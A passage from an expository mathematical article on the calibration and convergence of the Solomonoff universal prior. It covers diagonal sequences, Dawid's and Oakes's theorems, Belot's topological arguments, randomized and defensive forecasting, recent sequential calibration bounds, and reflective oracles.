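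The pair 01 begins at about a quarter of the positions in a random sequence, so these forecasts never stop. Losses elsewhere must offset some of the gains, because Levin's condition limits the total advantage of M′ over the coin. M′ must therefore repeatedly assign other bits probabilities below 1/2, so its forecasts on α keep moving above and below 1/2.

This is consistent with the fifty-percent theorem, because M′ has its own diagonal sequence, on which its forecasts approach 1/2, and α is a different sequence. It is also consistent with Solomonoff's theorem that M's forecasts converge with probability one, because a fair coin has zero probability of producing α.

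A commenter in the online discussion *Does Solomonoff always win?* claimed that the universal prior would treat the digits of Ω like a random string and that its forecasts for them would converge to 0.5. Ω's digits are Martin-Löf random, but that alone does not justify the claim. α is also random, and a program can approximate both Ω and α from below, the property Hutter and Muchnik used to defeat M′.

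*Open Problems in Universal Induction*, a list from 2009, still included the question of whether some other universal prior converges on every random sequence.

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) includes the problem because Hutter and Muchnik's proof covers only some universal priors. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf convergence of Solomonoff's mixture*, largely solved it by proving that every universal mixture fails to converge on some random sequence. Saarinen extended both results from the fair coin to other computable sources whose probabilities for the next bit never come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

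Lattimore and Hutter's theorem concerns mixtures of all semi-computable semimeasures. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that some semi-computable semimeasures dominate all others without being equivalent to such a mixture, so the theorem as stated does not rule out convergence for them.

A predictor can converge on every random sequence if it is less general than M. Hutter and Muchnik built a semi-computable semimeasure, W, by mixing only semimeasures that are close to being measures. If the data are random with respect to a computable measure, W's forecasts converge to that measure's probabilities. But W does not dominate every semi-computable semimeasure, so it is not a universal prior in Levin's sense.

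## Which kinds of calibration fail on the diagonal sequence

On M's diagonal sequence, the probability M gives a 1 approaches 1/2 and about half the bits are 1s, so M's errors cancel and it looks well calibrated when we pool all the rounds. The errors don't cancel when we separate the rounds where that probability is at least 1/2 from the rest, because the bit is always 0 in the first group and always 1 in the second.

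Except where stated, M here means the normalised universal prior, which has the same diagonal sequence.

### Comparing forecasts with frequencies

Let pₜ be the probability a predictor gives to a 1 in round t, and let bₜ be the bit that occurs. A selection rule picks the rounds to test. It may use the earlier bits and the forecast pₜ, but not bₜ, since otherwise it could pick only the rounds in which a 0 occurs. The calibration gap compares two averages over the selected rounds:

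gap = | average of pₜ − average of bₜ |

The gap is the difference between the predictor's average probability of a 1 and the frequency of 1s, both taken over the rounds a rule selects. If a weather forecaster's probabilities of rain average 0.3 over 200 selected days and it rains on 40 of them, the gap is 0.1. A predictor is calibrated under a rule if the gap approaches zero as the number of selected rounds grows, or if the rule selects only finitely many rounds.

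The most familiar rules use bins, such as all forecasts between 0.25 and 0.35. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), Belot uses just two bins, one for forecasts of 1/2 or more and one for those below 1/2. He calls a predictor that passes both tests high-low calibrated. A much stricter standard requires a predictor to pass the test under every computable selection rule.

Calibration alone does not make forecasts informative. Someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day will pass the bin tests without distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

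### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, studies a forecaster who starts with one probability distribution over all possible data and updates it on each day's events. He proves that, under any selection rule, this distribution gives probability one to the forecaster being calibrated. The proof considers the errors bₜ − pₜ in the selected rounds:

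1. Divide the first error by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on, and keep a running total.
2. By the forecaster's own probabilities, each new error has an expected value of zero given the earlier data. A running total with this property is a martingale.
3. The variance of a single bit is at most 1/4. The expected square of the total is therefore at most ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41, however many rounds there are.
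4. A martingale whose expected square stays bounded converges with probability one.
5. By a result called Kronecker's lemma, if this total converges, the plain average of the errors approaches zero.

The theorem applies to M because M is a probability distribution over sequences, so M gives probability zero to the event that it is miscalibrated. Every measure that M dominates, including every computable measure, also gives that event probability zero. M is therefore calibrated with probability one whenever the data come from a computable measure. Its diagonal sequence does not contradict the theorem, because M gives that sequence probability zero.

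Dawid found the result troubling. Suppose a forecaster names a median for the next day's highest temperature, judging higher and lower temperatures equally likely. Over many days, the temperature exceeds the median 80 percent of the time. An observer would conclude that the medians are too low. But by the forecaster's own distribution, these outcomes are like independent tosses of a fair coin, so the forecaster has no reason to move the next median. The forecaster already used all the earlier data to set it, and changing it would give the same event two different probabilities on the same information.

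Dawid accepts a form of what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that we should not give probability zero to anything we cannot reasonably ignore. Poor calibration is common in practice, yet a Bayesian must give probability zero to being poorly calibrated in the long run. Dawid would treat a personal distribution as provisional, like a statistical system for medical diagnosis, and revise or replace it if its record is poor. He admits that this breaks the Bayesian rules and may not improve the forecasts.

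Joseph Kadane, commenting on the paper, saw less of a problem. No finite record determines what happens in the limit, and the forecaster's distribution already specifies a response to every possible record. He asked why anyone should change the distribution when one of those records occurs.

The conflict would disappear if some distribution were calibrated on every sequence. Dawid thought this doubtful but not impossible.

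### No predictor is calibrated on every sequence

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, settled the question by imagining a nature that reacts to the forecasts. When the forecast probability of rain is x, it rains with a different probability f(x). Oakes sets f(x) to x + 1/2 when x is 1/2 or less, and to 1 − x when x is higher. After a forecast of 0.3, for example, it rains with probability 0.8, so if the forecaster says exactly 0.3 on infinitely many days, it rains on about 80 percent of them.

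This version needs some exact forecast to recur infinitely often, which may never happen. On a run of 1s, Laplace's rule gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, never repeating a value. Grouping nearby forecasts does not always help, because a forecast of 0.51 leads to rain with probability 0.49, which is almost the same.

A simpler opponent avoids both problems by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. Belot credits this stronger result to Oakes and to a comment that Dawid published alongside Oakes's paper. The opponent's rule is the one that produces the diagonal sequence, and the proof takes four steps:

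1. Every round has a forecast of at least 1/2 or one below 1/2, so at least one of the two groups is infinite.
2. In the high group, the bit is always 0 and the average forecast is at least 1/2.
3. In the low group, the bit is always 1 and the average forecast is below 1/2.
4. The gap is therefore at least 1/2 in any infinite group, so the predictor is not high-low calibrated.

The proof doesn't require the predictor to be computable. Choosing forecasts at random also doesn't help the forecaster if the opponent learns each probability before acting.

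Moving the boundary between the bins does not help either, because the opponent can adapt to it. Suppose the bins are 0–0.25, 0.25–0.75 and 0.75–1, with each boundary value in the higher bin. The opponent produces a 0 after any forecast in the top bin and a 1 after any other. The frequency of 1s is 0 in the top bin and 1 in the others, so calibration fails in every bin that the forecaster uses infinitely often. The same strategy works for any division into two or more bins.

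Mark Schervish, who also commented on Oakes's paper, proved that every predictor fails on uncountably many sequences. One way to construct them is to let the bits in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on take any values, and apply the diagonal rule in all other rounds. Only 20 of the first million rounds are free, too few to offset the errors in the rest. There are uncountably many ways to fill the free rounds, and each gives a different sequence.

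Schervish also showed that uncountably many sequences defeat all computable predictors at once. An opponent can build such a sequence by working against one predictor for a long stretch, then another, and returning to each infinitely often. If every stretch is much longer than all the earlier data, it leaves the current predictor with a large calibration error.

### The gap appears when a bin ends at one half

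On M's diagonal sequence, both of Belot's bins contain infinitely many rounds, because 0s and 1s each make up about half the sequence. In the rounds with forecasts of at least 1/2, the frequency of 1s is 0. M's forecasts approach 1/2, so the gap approaches 0.5. The low bin has the same gap in the opposite direction, since its bits are all 1s. (Ties belong in the high bin, because the diagonal rule outputs a 0 after a tie.)

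If the bin instead runs from 0.45 to 0.55, the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of 1s approaches zero. M dominates the fair coin, so only finitely many forecasts fall outside this bin, at most 65 with the constant of 2^(−10) used earlier. Inside the bin, the average forecast and the frequency of 1s both approach 1/2.

The result for a bin depends on whether 1/2 lies on its edge or inside it. For example, M fails in the bin 0.5–0.6 but passes in 0.45–0.55, which has the same width. M also passes in the bins 0–0.25, 0.25–0.75 and 0.75–1 but still fails the high-low test, even though Belot describes high-low calibration as weak enough to follow from just about any interesting notion of calibration.

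A bin that starts slightly above 1/2, such as 0.501–0.6, is an intermediate case. Every forecast in it is wrong, so its gap is above 0.5 for as long as it receives forecasts. However, at most 3,462 of M's forecasts ever differ from 1/2 by 0.001 or more, so M passes this test in the limit only because the bin eventually stops receiving forecasts.

The table compares M with two computable predictors, each tested on its own diagonal sequence. That sequence is 0101… for both Laplace's rule and the predictor that assigns probability 0.9 to a repeat of the last bit.

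| Rounds tested | Gap for M | Gap for Laplace's rule | Gap for 0.9 on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 |
| Forecasts from 0.45 to 0.55 | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 | Only one round |
| Forecasts of 0.5 or more | Approaches 0.5 | 0.5 | Approaches 0.9 |
| Forecasts from 0.85 to 0.95 | At most five rounds | No rounds | 0.9 |
| Rounds that follow a 1 | Approaches 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

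The third predictor keeps assigning probability 0.9 to a bit that never occurs. The gap is 0.9 whether the bin starts at 0.9 or has 0.9 well inside it. The predictor passes only when a bin is wide enough to combine its forecasts of 0.9 with its forecasts of 0.1, so that the opposite errors cancel.

Laplace's rule resembles M in the bin tests but fails the test in the last row. Dawid proposed that same test, which selects only rounds that follow a 1, to reveal patterns that Laplace's rule misses. He also remarked that the rule passes ordinary bin tests whenever the frequency of 1s converges. On 0101…, it passes for every bin except those with an edge at 1/2.

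M passes the last test because its diagonal sequence is random. It also passes under any other selection rule that a program can apply using only the earlier bits. If the frequency of 1s in the selected rounds kept returning to 60 percent, for example, a computable predictor could use the rule to build an unlimited lead over the coin, which is impossible on a random sequence.

The high-low test can detect the failure only because it uses M's own forecasts, which no program can compute. Someone told in each round whether M's forecast was above or below 1/2 could predict every bit with certainty, and their loss would be at least 1 bit per round lower than M's. By this standard the failure is large, even though M's total loss is within 10 bits of the coin's.

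Dawid also allows bins that narrow over time. Suppose the bin in round t runs from 1/2 − 1/√t to 1/2 + 1/√t. In the first million rounds, any forecast outside the bin differs from 1/2 by more than 0.001, so at most 3,462 forecasts, or about 0.35 percent, fall outside it. This share approaches zero as the sequence continues, so M still passes. If the bin narrows faster than 1/t, the bound on M's errors no longer guarantees that most forecasts fall inside it, and the rounds with forecasts inside it may not have a balanced mix of 0s and 1s.

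### How common the failing sequences are

Dawid pointed out in reply to Schervish that every computable Bayesian forecaster gives probability zero to the whole set of sequences that defeat all computable predictors. An uncountable set can still be negligible in this sense. But a Bayesian's own distribution may be a poor guide to how common their failures are. Belot offers a measure of size that does not depend on any distribution.

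His measure comes from topology. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if we can extend any finite string so that no sequence beginning with the longer string belongs to the set. The sequences that never contain 111 form such a set, because we can add 111 to the end of any string. A meagre set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. Topologists call a property typical if the sequences without it form a meagre set.

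Belot proves that, for any predictor, failure of high-low calibration is typical. His proof uses a game in which two players take turns adding a finite string of any length to a growing sequence. Player 1 wants the predictor to be high-low calibrated on the resulting infinite sequence, and Player 2 wants it to fail. By a known theorem, the sequences on which the predictor is high-low calibrated form a meagre set exactly when Player 2 can always win.

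Player 2 wins by using each turn to apply the diagonal rule until one of the two bins has a gap of at least 0.25. This always takes a finite number of bits. For example, if the players have already written 1,000 bits, 10,000 more are enough, because at least 5,000 of them fall in the same bin, and each contributes an error of at least 0.5 in the same direction. Player 1 can shrink the gap on the next turn, but Player 2 then produces another gap of at least 0.25. At least one bin therefore has a gap of at least 0.25 infinitely often.

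There are only countably many computable predictors, and a countable union of meagre sets is meagre, so a typical sequence defeats every computable predictor. Belot's result is therefore a poor reason to prefer one computable predictor to another, or to M, which also fails on typical sequences.

In a sequence that is typical in Belot's sense, the frequency of 1s keeps rising to at least 99 percent and falling to 1 percent or less forever, which has probability zero for a fair coin. After 1,000 bits, for example, a player can add 99,000 ones to bring the frequency to at least 99 percent. On a later turn, adding 99 times as many zeros as there are earlier bits brings it down to 1 percent or less. M's diagonal sequence is not typical, because its frequency of 1s settles at one half.

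Belot argues against the view that rationality requires us to be certain, as Bayesians are, of succeeding at a task even when we know that success is rare among the possibilities. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), he makes a related argument about learning whether a hypothesis is true. He considers Bayesians who are open-minded in the sense that, whatever the data so far, further data could still move them to either side of the question. He shows that they fail to converge to the truth on typical sequences, although they are certain that they will.

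In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues reply that Belot's topological standard defeats itself, because it requires extreme opinions about matters such as long-run frequencies. For example, frequencies keep swinging in typical sequences, so anyone who treated those sequences as the likely ones would have to be nearly certain that frequencies never settle. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, answer that Belot never endorsed such a strong standard. They think a better version of his argument remains, in which the fault is making certainty compulsory.

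Adam Elga's *Bayesian Humility* (2016) proposes giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probability of infinitely many non-overlapping events is the sum of their probabilities. Without this rule, the probabilities of finite strings no longer determine the probability of long-run success, so a Bayesian may doubt that they will succeed in the long run. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) argues that the beliefs Elga, Nielsen and Stewart would permit are deceptive, not modest.

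Whether failure is typical also depends on what the Bayesian is trying to learn. According to *Pride and Probability* (2024), convergence to the truth is topologically typical for several natural classes of problem, but every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it is not. These results concern convergence, so they don't affect Belot's theorem on calibration.

The probabilistic and topological answers are therefore opposite, and both are correct. Dawid's theorem is more informative about M if we think the data come from some computable measure. It gives no guarantee against an opponent who can see M's forecasts, and proving that such an opponent can defeat M doesn't require topology.

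### Demski's stronger requirement

Abram Demski, who had discussed the Berry argument with Dai in 2009, was later asked online what proof would satisfy him that Solomonoff induction has no problems with convergence or calibration. The questioner mentioned that Aram Ebtekar had worked on showing that it converges to 50 percent on adversarial sequences. Demski replied that this would be a much weaker guarantee than calibration. He wanted a proof that, for every range such as 79 to 81 percent, the frequency of success among predictions in that range eventually enters the range and stays there. He also wanted the probabilities of hidden bits, such as the bits of the program generating the data, to converge.

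Oakes's result shows that no predictor can meet the requirement for every range and every sequence. M fails even in Demski's example. Consider a sequence in which the next bit is 0 whenever M gives a 1 a probability of 79 percent or more, and 1 otherwise. M never gives the bit that occurs a higher probability than a coin that lands on 1 with probability 79 percent, so its forecasts approach 79 percent, by the argument used earlier for the fair coin. Forecasts of 79 percent or more keep occurring, because a long enough run of 1s always raises M's forecast above that level. A 0 follows every such forecast, and all but finitely many of them lie between 79 and 81 percent.

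Calibration holds on the same sequence for a range of 78 to 80 percent, because almost all the forecasts fall within the range and the frequency of 1s approaches 79 percent. Demski allowed for weaker versions of his requirement, and a natural one would not count failures that disappear when we move the edges of the bins slightly. It is harder to determine whether M meets this version on every sequence.

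The counterexample that Hutter and Muchnik built to disprove convergence shows that one universal prior is not calibrated on a random sequence, α. Without normalisation, their prior M′ gives 0 a probability of at least 2/3 at about a quarter of the positions in α. A calibrated predictor gains on the fair coin whenever its forecasts differ from 1/2. If it gives a bit a probability of 2/3 and is right two-thirds of the time, it gains about 0.08 bits per round on average.

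If M′ were calibrated on α, it would therefore gain at least 0.02 bits per round overall, or about 20,000 bits in a million rounds. Rare but enormous losses could not cancel this gain, because the forecasts M′ makes for the bits of α never come close to zero. But α is random, which limits the total gain of M′ to a fixed number of bits, so M′ is miscalibrated on α. If the bins are narrow enough, some of them will show a lasting gap wherever we put the edges.

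This argument does not cover the normalised version of M′, because normalising raises some probabilities and may remove the limit on the total gain. It also does not cover every universal prior. Lattimore and Hutter proved that every universal mixture fails to converge on some random sequence, but a mixture fails to converge even if its forecasts stray from 1/2 only rarely, as long as they do so infinitely often. If they stray rarely enough, small losses in the many other rounds could offset the gains and leave no lasting gap in any bin.

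Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that under a stricter test of calibration, any two sequences of forecasts that both pass on the same data must agree in the limit. Suppose one predictor gives a 1 at least 0.1 more probability than another does in infinitely many rounds. If we select those rounds, the frequency of 1s in them cannot match both average forecasts. Sterkenburg reports that for any two predictors of the Solomonoff–Levin kind, there are sequences on which their forecasts do not converge to the same values. On such a sequence, at least one of the two must fail this kind of test. However, the test selects rounds by comparing two predictors' forecasts, while Demski's requirement only sorts one predictor's forecasts into ranges.

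Ebtekar does not appear to have published a result on calibration. A mailing-list post by Ebtekar (2022), *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, is instead about how the theory might justify probabilistic reasoning by agents that evolved to make decisions. It seems to be an open question whether moving the bin edges removes every calibration failure of the normalised universal prior.

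## Predictors that avoid the contradiction

A diagonal sequence defeats calibration only if the opponent knows the exact forecast before choosing each bit and the test has a sharp cutoff at 1/2, so that forecasts of 0.4999 and 0.5001 land in different bins. A forecaster can avoid this failure if it hides its forecast until the bit is fixed, or if the test changes gradually with the forecast. Reflective oracles and logical induction use similar devices to give consistent probabilities to claims about their own output. None of these methods yields a computable predictor that learns every computable pattern, which Putnam's argument shows is impossible.

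### Drawing the forecast at random

Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks the bits. Nature wins if the forecaster is not allowed to randomise, as Oakes's 1985 proof also implies. But a forecaster who draws each forecast at random can make the expected calibration error as small as they like, whatever bits Nature picks. Nature may know the forecaster's method and every past forecast, but must choose each bit without seeing the current draw.

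Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple procedure of this kind. The forecaster uses only the values 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1, and keeps a running gap for each value: the number of rainy days that followed it, minus the number it predicted. Suppose it has rained on 46 of the 100 days with a forecast of 0.4, and on 47 of the 100 days with a forecast of 0.5. The gaps are +6 and −3, so 0.4 has been too low and 0.5 too high. The forecaster now announces 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3, which makes the average gap zero:

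1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × (−3) = 0

The table gives the change in the sum of the squared gaps, which measures how bad the record is.

| Forecast drawn | Change if it rains | Change if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (probability 1/3) | +7.56 | −4.64 |
| 0.5 (probability 2/3) | −2.75 | +3.25 |
| Average | +0.69 | +0.62 |

The average rise is nearly the same whether it rains or stays dry. If the weather could depend on the draw, with rain after 0.4 and a dry day after 0.5, the average rise would be 4.69, about seven times as much.

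If some value has a gap of exactly zero, the forecaster announces that value. Otherwise, a suitable pair of neighbouring values exists, because the gap is never negative for a forecast of 0 and never positive for a forecast of 1, so its sign changes somewhere in between. Foster and Hart prove that a slight variant, based on average errors instead of total gaps, brings the average calibration error down to 1/(2N), which is 0.05 for forecasts in steps of a tenth.

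Hiding the draw also protects the forecaster from the high-low test. If the forecaster announces 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability, Nature cannot put all the 1s after 0.49 and all the 0s after 0.51. Whatever bits it picks, the random draws leave nearly the same proportion of 1s in each bin.

### How fast the error can shrink

In *Calibrated Forecasts*, Hart (2022) writes up a short proof of the theorem, which he first presented as a proof in 1995. If the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, including any randomising, they could work out the probability of rain each day and announce it. So the forecaster has a calibrated reply to each of Nature's strategies. By von Neumann's minimax theorem for finite games, the forecaster has a single random strategy that does equally well against all of them. Hart shows that N³ rounds are enough for an average error of at most 1/N.

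The cube comes from balancing two errors. Rounding to a grid of N values adds an error of about 1/N per round. The error due to chance grows as the grid gets finer, because each value is used in only T/N of the T rounds. These chance gaps add up to about √(NT), or √(N/T) per round. The two errors are equal when T is N³. The total error after T rounds, meaning the sum of the absolute gaps over all the values the forecaster has used, is then of the order of T^(2/3), the bound that Foster and Vohra established.

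For two decades nobody improved this bound or the lower bound of √T, which follows from the fluctuations of a fair coin. Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised the lower bound to T^0.528 in 2021. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) raised it further and proved the first upper bound with an exponent below 2/3, without giving an explicit exponent. The minimax argument does not supply an efficient forecaster, but *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives one that also achieves an exponent below 2/3. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Eric Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the first explicit exponent.

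| Bound on total error | Growth | At a million rounds, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Upper, Foster and Vohra | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Upper, Dai and Fishelson | T^0.66294 | about 9,500 |
| Lower, Dagan and colleagues | T^0.54389 | about 1,830 |
| Lower, fair coin | T^0.5 | 1,000 |

The last column only illustrates the growth rates, since the constants could easily outweigh the differences.

The recent progress relies on a board game that Qiao and Valiant devised and Dagan and colleagues modified. One player points to an empty cell in a row of n cells. The other may remove any minus signs to its left and any plus signs to its right, and then puts a plus or a minus in the cell. Each cell stands for a range of forecasts, and its sign shows whether past forecasts there were too low (plus) or too high (minus). If a cell has a minus and the current probability of a 1 lies to its right, repeating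 the old forecast would be too low and cancel some of the earlier error. Removing a sign represents this correction. Dagan and colleagues proved that if the second player can keep the number of remaining signs to about n^(1−ε) after n rounds, a forecaster can keep the total error to about T^(2/3−ε/18).

### What random forecasts give up

The guarantee depends on keeping the draw secret. Foster and Hart point out that an opponent who sees it before acting can still ruin the predictor's record, just as a random strategy in a game stops being optimal once the other player knows which move was drawn.

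Randomising does not help with universal prediction either. If the procedure is computable, the forecaster's probability of a 1, averaged over all possible draws, is itself a computable predictor with a computable diagonal sequence. On that sequence, the correct bit gets an average probability of at most 1/2 in every round. The average log loss over the draws is never less than the log loss of the average probability, so the expected loss is at least 1 bit per round, while a predictor that computes the sequence has zero loss.

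### Tests that change gradually

The other way to avoid the contradiction is to leave the forecasts open and soften the test. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, give an example of why this might be desirable. On a sequence with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, a constant forecast of 1/2 has zero error. Adding a tiny, different amount to each forecast puts each round in its own bin and raises the total error to about half the number of rounds, even though the forecasts have hardly changed.

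Sham Kakade and Dean Foster proposed weak calibration in 2004 to remove this sensitivity. Each forecast counts towards a bin with a weight that varies continuously with the forecast, rather than being either in or out. A bin for forecasts around 0.7, for example, might give full weight to 0.7, half weight to 0.69 and 0.71, and none to 0.68 and 0.72. A forecaster can pass every test of this kind without randomising.

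The easiest proof for bits is in a 2005 paper by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, *Defensive Forecasting*. They express a test as a gambler, called Skeptic, who bets against the forecasts and gets rich if the forecasts are bad. In each round Skeptic first announces a stake S(p) for every forecast p that the forecaster might make. The forecaster then chooses p, the bit b occurs, and Skeptic's capital changes by

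S(p) × (b − p)

A positive stake is a bet on 1 and a negative stake is a bet on 0. Suppose Skeptic's stake is S(p) = 2 − 5p, where p is the forecast, so Skeptic bets on 1 when the forecast is below 0.4 and on 0 when it is above 0.4. If the forecast is 0.3, the stake is 0.5, and Skeptic wins 0.35 if the bit is 1. If the forecast is 0.6, the stake is −1, and Skeptic wins 0.6 if the bit is 0. The forecaster therefore says 0.4, which makes the stake zero, and Skeptic wins nothing whichever bit occurs.

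Such a forecast is always available if S is continuous:

1. If S is positive for some forecasts and negative for others, the intermediate value theorem says that it is zero somewhere in between. The forecaster chooses that point.
2. If S is positive everywhere, the forecaster says 1. The change is then S(1) × (b − 1), which is never positive.
3. If S is negative everywhere, the forecaster says 0. The change is S(0) × b, which is never positive either.

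Skeptic's capital therefore never rises, even if an opponent sees the forecast before choosing the bit. Foster and Hart call this property leakiness, and random forecasts lack it.

The diagonal rule corresponds to a stake that jumps from +1 for forecasts below 1/2 to −1 for all others, so it is never zero. Skeptic bets on 1 after a forecast of 0.49 and on 0 after a forecast of 0.5, and gains at least 0.5 every time if the opponent supplies those bits. If the stake falls steadily from +1 at 0.49 to −1 at 0.51, it is zero at 0.5. The forecaster can then say 0.5, and Skeptic gains nothing whichever bit the opponent chooses.

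### From a betting game to calibration

A single Skeptic can test many bins at once by dividing the starting capital among accounts, one for each bin and each direction of error. An account for a bin with weights w(p) stakes a small fraction ε of its current capital, times w(p), so each round multiplies it by 1 + ε w(p)(b − p). Suppose an account starts with a thousandth of the total. No account can go below zero and the total never grows, so this one can never multiply its money by more than 1,000. Taking natural logarithms and using the inequality ln(1 + t) ≥ t − t² gives

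weighted average of (b − p) ≤ 6.9/(εW) + ε

where W is the total weight in the bin so far and 6.9 is ln 1,000. With ε = 0.01 and a weight of one million, the bits can exceed the forecasts by at most 0.011 on average. A second account limits the error in the other direction, and accounts with smaller values of ε drive both limits towards zero.

Vovk and colleagues simplify the result to a rule they call K29. For each possible forecast, K29 adds up the past errors b − p, giving more weight to those whose forecasts were closer to that value. It then forecasts the value at which the total is zero. They ran it on 1,000 fair coin flips, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. During the coin flips, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule. They fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. When the ones began, the forecasts rose but lingered near 0.5, where they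 had been for the first 1,000 rounds.

We can also run K29 against the diagonal rule, counting only very close forecasts as near. If it starts at 1/2, its forecasts are roughly 0.5, 0, 0.25, 0.375, 0.44 and 0.47, each about halfway between the highest forecast that proved too low and the lowest that proved too high. Vovk and colleagues conclude that with ever narrower bins, the forecasts must approach 1/2. They must still fail the high-low test, but no continuous test can detect the failure, and neither can an observer who sees only a limited number of decimal places.

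According to Ji and Gu, Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found a deterministic forecaster in 2025. On any sequence of T bits, including the forecaster's own diagonal sequence, its forecasts are within a total distance of 2√T + 1 of forecasts that are perfectly calibrated in the strict sense. After a million rounds, changing each forecast by an average of at most about 0.002 would make them all perfectly calibrated.

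Ji and Gu proved that √T is the best possible rate, even for random forecasters. Their opponent uses a coin biased in the direction of the accumulated error, so if there have been more 1s than the forecasts predicted, another 1 becomes more likely. A fair coin would not be enough, because the forecaster could cancel past errors by adjusting later forecasts slightly. With the biased coin, the forecaster can cancel an excess of 1s only by announcing a probability higher than the coin's true probability of a 1, which is already raised. High forecasts then tend to be too high and low ones too low, which a gradual test detects.

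### What gradual tests give up

Anyone who acts on a sharp threshold is applying a discontinuous test. Suppose a gambler bets one dollar at even odds on whichever bit the forecaster considers more likely. On the diagonal sequence, the gambler loses a dollar every round, however close the forecasts are to 1/2. If the gambler stakes an amount proportional to the distance between the forecast and 1/2, the loss per round approaches zero as the forecasts approach 1/2.

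Foster and Hart argue that gradual tests are enough for most decisions, because the choice of action hardly matters near the threshold. This is true when the forecast is roughly right about the next event, but not when an opponent reacts to the forecast, as the gambler's losses show. Only a gradual or random response is safe against such an opponent.

Randomness and continuity are two forms of the same remedy. If the forecaster adds a random amount between −0.01 and 0.01 to a forecast p, Skeptic's average stake under the jumping test falls steadily from +1 at p = 0.49 to −1 at p = 0.51, exactly as in the softened test. At p = 0.5 the average stake is zero, and Skeptic's expected gain drops from at least 0.5 to 0.005. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, derives the random version of the theorem from the continuous one by smoothing Skeptic's bets in a similar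 way. In the other direction, randomly rounding a deterministic forecast to a nearby grid value yields ordinary calibration. This result is Kakade and Foster's, and *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) explains it.

### A machine that contradicts its own forecast

Calibrated forecasters need not learn patterns. The universal prior does learn them, but none of the programs it mixes can compute it. Reflective oracles allow a predictor to be one of its own hypotheses. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced these oracles as a way to model players who can reason about each other without limit.

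A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that machine A outputs a 1 greater than p?", where A may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of a yes. It makes a new random draw each time, even for a repeated question.

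Consider a machine that asks whether its own probability of outputting a 1 is greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite: 0 after a yes, 1 after a no. Let q be the probability that the oracle says yes. The machine outputs a 1 with probability 1 − q, and there are three cases:

1. If 1 − q is above 1/2, the oracle must say yes, so q is 1. But then 1 − q is 0, which is a contradiction.
2. If 1 − q is below 1/2, the oracle must say no, so q is 0. But then 1 − q is 1, which is also a contradiction.
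3. If 1 − q is exactly 1/2, the oracle may say yes with probability 1/2, and everything is consistent.

The machine must therefore output a 1 with probability exactly 1/2. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that this holds for every reflective oracle. If the machine's query uses another threshold, such as 0.79, the same three cases give a probability of exactly 0.79.

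Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle answers all such questions consistently at once. Their main example is matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A predictor and its diagonal opponent play this game. Two deterministic players who could foresee each other's moves would lead to a contradiction. If both use a reflective oracle, however, each plays heads with probability 1/2, which is the standard solution in game theory.

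The random answers also limit what a machine can learn from the oracle. Jan Leike and colleagues proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that no machine can use a reflective oracle to decide which programs halt. They also showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, though none is computable.

### A universal predictor inside its own class

The oracle also turns the semimeasure defined by any machine with access to it into a true measure. Suppose a machine outputs a 1 with probability 0.40, a 0 with probability 0.45, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle's answers about this machine must switch from yes to no at some threshold between 0.40 and 0.55, and that threshold serves as the probability of a 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how a program can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range.

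Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies the predictor R formed by mixing all these measures. R dominates every measure in the class, and a machine with the oracle can compute its forecasts, so R also belongs to the class. No ordinary oracle makes this possible. With a halting oracle, for example, the forecasts of the corresponding universal prior are again one level above what machines with that oracle can compute.

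The diagonal machine for R queries the oracle on whether R's probability of a 1 is above 1/2 and outputs the opposite. The machine is in the class, so R dominates it by a factor c. Whenever R's forecast differs from 1/2, the machine's next bit is certain and R gives it a probability below 1/2, so R incurs more than 1 bit of regret. The expected total regret is at most log(1/c), so if c is 2^(−10), the expected number of such rounds is below 10. In the other rounds, R's forecast is exactly 1/2 and the machine's output depends on the oracle's random answer.

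R passes even the high-low test on these data, with probability one. Only finitely many forecasts fall below 1/2, and since R's forecasts converge to the true probabilities, the frequency of 1s among the outcomes with forecasts of at least 1/2 approaches 1/2.

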